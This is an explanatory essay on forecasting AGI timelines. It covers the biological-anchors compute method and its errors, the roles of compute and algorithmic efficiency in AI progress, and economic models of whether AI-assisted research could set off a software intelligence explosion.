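The biological-anchors method uses more information. Ajeya Cotra, then Davidson's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known version in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains the method and looks back at how it did. It has three steps:

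1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train the target system with the methods of the day, using comparisons with biology.
2. Project the effective compute that developers will have, by multiplying their spending by the compute each dollar buys and by the gains from better methods.
3. Read off the date when the supply reaches the requirement.

Davidson's report gives figures for some of the comparisons. A brain may do the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP a second, and 30 years last about 10^9 seconds, so growing up takes about 10^24 FLOP. The comparison with evolution involves the most computation. Cotra put the total for all the nervous systems of our animal ancestors and their contemporaries at 10^41 FLOP.

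A child doesn't start from random weights, so the estimate for a human upbringing leaves out the compute evolution used to produce the child's prior. By 2024, the largest language models had used roughly 10^25 FLOP, ten times the upbringing estimate, without becoming AGI. The 17 orders of magnitude between the upbringing and evolution estimates are a rough measure of how much compute it could take to find the missing prior by evolution's method. Gradient-based training may find one with far less compute, or may be unable to find one at all.

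A forecaster who is unsure where in this range the answer lies could spread their probability evenly over the orders of magnitude. Davidson tries this from 10^21 FLOP, enough to run a brain for two weeks, to 10^41. He reserves a 20% chance that 10^41 isn't enough, which leaves 4% for each of the 20 orders of magnitude. Training runs up to 2020 had ruled out nearly three of them. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 15% or 29%, depending on which of his two spending scenarios is used.

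Under this prior, unlike under the counting rule, each failure makes success at the next order of magnitude more likely, because fewer orders of magnitude remain where the answer could be.

The amount of compute evolution used may be a poor guide to how much neural networks will need. Networks could level off at 10^30 FLOP and never improve, whatever brute-force evolution would have achieved with more. But a very slow solution does show that a problem is solvable, and people have often found algorithms many orders of magnitude faster than the first one. Spreading probability evenly between the two end points seems reasonable for someone who knows only those points, but most forecasters know more.

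Cotra's method therefore depends on a version of the scaling hypothesis. It assumes that some amount of compute would be enough with the existing kind of network, and that better methods only reduce that amount. If AGI needs an ingredient that nobody has invented, such as the lifelong learning that Sutton wants, the date when the supply of compute reaches the estimate is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, objected to the report partly because he expected a change of paradigm that couldn't be modeled as a steady fall in the compute required.

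### What the forecast got wrong

Cotra's central date for AGI was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten considers this about twenty years too late and attributes the error to her projection of growth in effective compute. Cotra, and Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year. A 2025 review by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, put the real figure at 10.7 times, with compute growing 3.6 times a year and methods becoming three times as efficient each year.

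Suppose, as a simplified example, that AGI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3 had. Reaching that level would take 22 years if effective compute grew 3.6 times a year, but only 12 if it grew 10.7 times a year.

Most of the error, about three-quarters on a log scale, came from methods. Cotra expected them to improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so her forecast for compute must have been a factor of around 2.8, not far below 3.6. For methods, she relied mainly on a study of image recognition that measured progress towards an easy target, which tends to make new methods look unimportant. She also warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

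Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports a less obvious problem, found by a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra guessed that the machine-learning methods of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, even though methods improve nearly 200-fold in twenty years at her own slow rate. This is more worrying than a wrong growth rate, because the guess is supposed to describe how far existing methods are from the goal.

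Using Epoch's growth rates in Davidson's version moves the predicted date to 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a good sign for the method because it matches what many people in the field now expect, but this only compares one forecast with others. We can check the growth rates, but not the estimate of how much compute AGI needs, because nobody has built it.

Compute has also grown faster than Davidson's 2021 scenarios assumed. At 3.6 times a year, all the growth that his cheaper scenario allowed up to 2036 would take six years. Even so, a prior of this kind doesn't give AGI a high probability. Updated for this faster growth, his counting rule gives about a 10% chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026, compared with under 3% when it counts years instead of compute.

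### What would happen if compute stopped growing?

A forecaster may care more about how much progress depends on continued growth in compute than about a single date. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which puts models and tests on one scale as Ho, Denain and colleagues proposed, has been rising by about 15 points a year. We can divide that rise between compute and methods.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient. Together they multiply effective compute by 15. Since log₁₀ 3 is 0.48 and log₁₀ 15 is 1.18, methods supply 41% of the growth. If each order of magnitude is worth the same number of points, the index would rise by about 6 points a year with compute frozen. The answer changes with the estimate for methods:

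| Yearly gain from methods | Share of growth | Points a year with compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 23% | 3.4 |
| 3 times | 41% | 6.1 |
| 6 times | 53% | 7.9 |
| 10 times | 59% | 8.8 |

Under the middle estimates, the progress that developers now make in one year would take about two to two and a half years.

This is probably too optimistic about methods, because many of them help only at scale. Forethought reports that efficiency rose about 21,400 times from 2017 to 2025 at the amounts of compute developers actually used, but only 155 times at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Those gains are equivalent to 3.5 and 1.9 times a year. Using the lower rate in the same calculation reduces the growth with compute frozen from 6.5 points a year to 3.3.

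However, 10^18 FLOP is about ten million times less than the largest runs of 2024 used, and most of the 155-fold gain came from one change, the move to the transformer. If compute were frozen at today's level, researchers would be working with budgets at which they have had little time to look for ideas. Forethought argues that scale-dependence could therefore raise the estimate of future progress as well as lower it, since each new level of compute may make new useful methods possible.

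The calculation also counts only training compute. If developers froze the size of their training runs but kept buying chips, they could run models longer on each problem or make more attempts, and scores would rise faster than in the table. If they froze all their compute, every extra experiment would take chips from training or from customers, so researchers would find new methods more slowly unless AI systems made them more productive.

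Growth in training compute may slow, but it is unlikely to stop completely. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites Epoch's estimate that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, which is about 3.3 times a year. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they take a growing share of that stock. At those rates, if the largest run used 5% of the stock today, the largest run in about seven years would need all of it. Eventually, the largest runs can grow no faster than the supply of chips, which depends on electricity and investment.

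If compute growth slowed from fivefold to twofold a year while methods kept improving three- to sixfold a year, the index would still rise by 10 or 11 points a year. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow therefore need not expect progress to stop.

### Could better methods accelerate on their own?

So far, methods have improved at a steady rate. But AI systems now help with AI research, so better methods could speed up the search for still better ones. If this feedback were strong enough, progress could accelerate even without more chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

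Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, summarises the strength of the feedback in one number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is 2, each doubling of research inputs doubles efficiency twice. If AI systems do all the research, doubling efficiency also lets the same chips do twice as much research. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1. With an r of 2, each doubling takes about 70% as long as the last. With an r of 0.5, it takes twice as long, and progress keeps slowing.

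Estimates of r from past data tend to be too high for this purpose, because developers found and used those methods while compute was growing. During a software intelligence explosion, a new method would have to be useful at the same scale at which researchers found it.

Davidson thinks the distortion is small because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. He illustrates the distortion with made-up numbers for two models trained a year apart. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tries the 2026 methods with 10^25 FLOP, it might find them only 2.5 times as efficient.

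Measuring more often would shrink this difference, but it could still matter. Since r depends on growth rates, we should compare logarithms, and log 2.5 is about 24% smaller than log 3.3. That would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, below the threshold. The numbers are invented, so we can't infer the true size of the correction from them, but if r is close to 1, even a modest correction could move it below the threshold. Davidson asks companies to publish the second comparison, which they could make with one training run that uses the new methods at the old budget.

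Forethought's November 2026 podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* discusses a related obstacle: automated researchers with small budgets for experiments may miss methods that work only at scale.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the feedback into parts. Their basic test is whether a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the pace of further improvement by more than 1%, with human labour and compute held fixed. There are two ways it can do so. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find, and more capable AI helps with the research:

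total feedback = effect of earlier discoveries + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research)

For example, if the three effects are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.9 and progress slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and the last effect rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. The acceleration may not last, because the effects can weaken later if researchers run short of data or of compute for experiments.

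Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress will accelerate only if each extra point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents launched, and they see signs that it is rising. If methods alone raised the index by 7 points in a year, as in the earlier calculation, a 9% gain per point would make research about 1.8 times as productive. Research would need to be about 2.7 times as productive just to keep up the pace, because new ideas would be harder to find by then.

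This puts the feedback below the threshold but within reach of it, though the estimate is weak. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, called the calibration "very loose" and said it was meant as a first draft.

Others read the evidence differently. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli simulated many combinations of plausible values, and a software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of them. He finds that AI is probably learning to do new research tasks fast enough for an explosion, but the cost of the tasks it already does may not be falling fast enough. Uncertainty about how fast that cost is falling accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his result.

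A figure of 49% suggests that the public data can't settle the matter. Models like these may also be biased towards predicting acceleration, because they usually assume that running twice as many AI researchers roughly doubles the research. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly help to solve many problems faster, and help much less with a single very hard problem. This fits the evidence from repeated attempts at open mathematical problems, where spending far more on the same model produced only a few more solutions.

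Each round of even a strong feedback loop takes time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't reach infinity at a fixed date unless the time for each round rapidly approaches zero. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the twentieth would have to take about six hours. A developer that needs weeks to train each new model couldn't double that fast. Ord adds that progress could still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

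A smaller acceleration would still be important. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites Davidson's March 2025 estimate that the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one year, with as many as ten possible. On Epoch's index, three years of recent progress is about 45 points.

### What current forecasts assume about compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects rapid progress. In early 2026 its lead forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reason for the change was a new version of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person.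 Developers were increasing compute rapidly throughout the period those measurements cover, so anyone who extends the trend in time horizons assumes that compute will keep growing rapidly or that something else will make up for slower growth.

Ord, by contrast, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. His low estimates of the returns to reinforcement learning also suggest a slowdown. The two forecasts differ on whether AI's help with research can make up for low returns. Both could be right for a while, because an automated coder could still arrive by mid-2028 even if progress is slower than in 2026.

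The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave much later dates in its survey of April and May 2026. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. The institute's superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, said 2047. These dates are later partly because the survey's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An automated coder could arrive decades earlier without contradicting the panel's forecasts.

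A panel's median also doesn't reflect a single assumption about compute. One expert may expect a chip shortage, while another expects plenty of compute but thinks the methods will fail. They would react in opposite ways to news of a giant new data centre, even if both had answered 2050. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.
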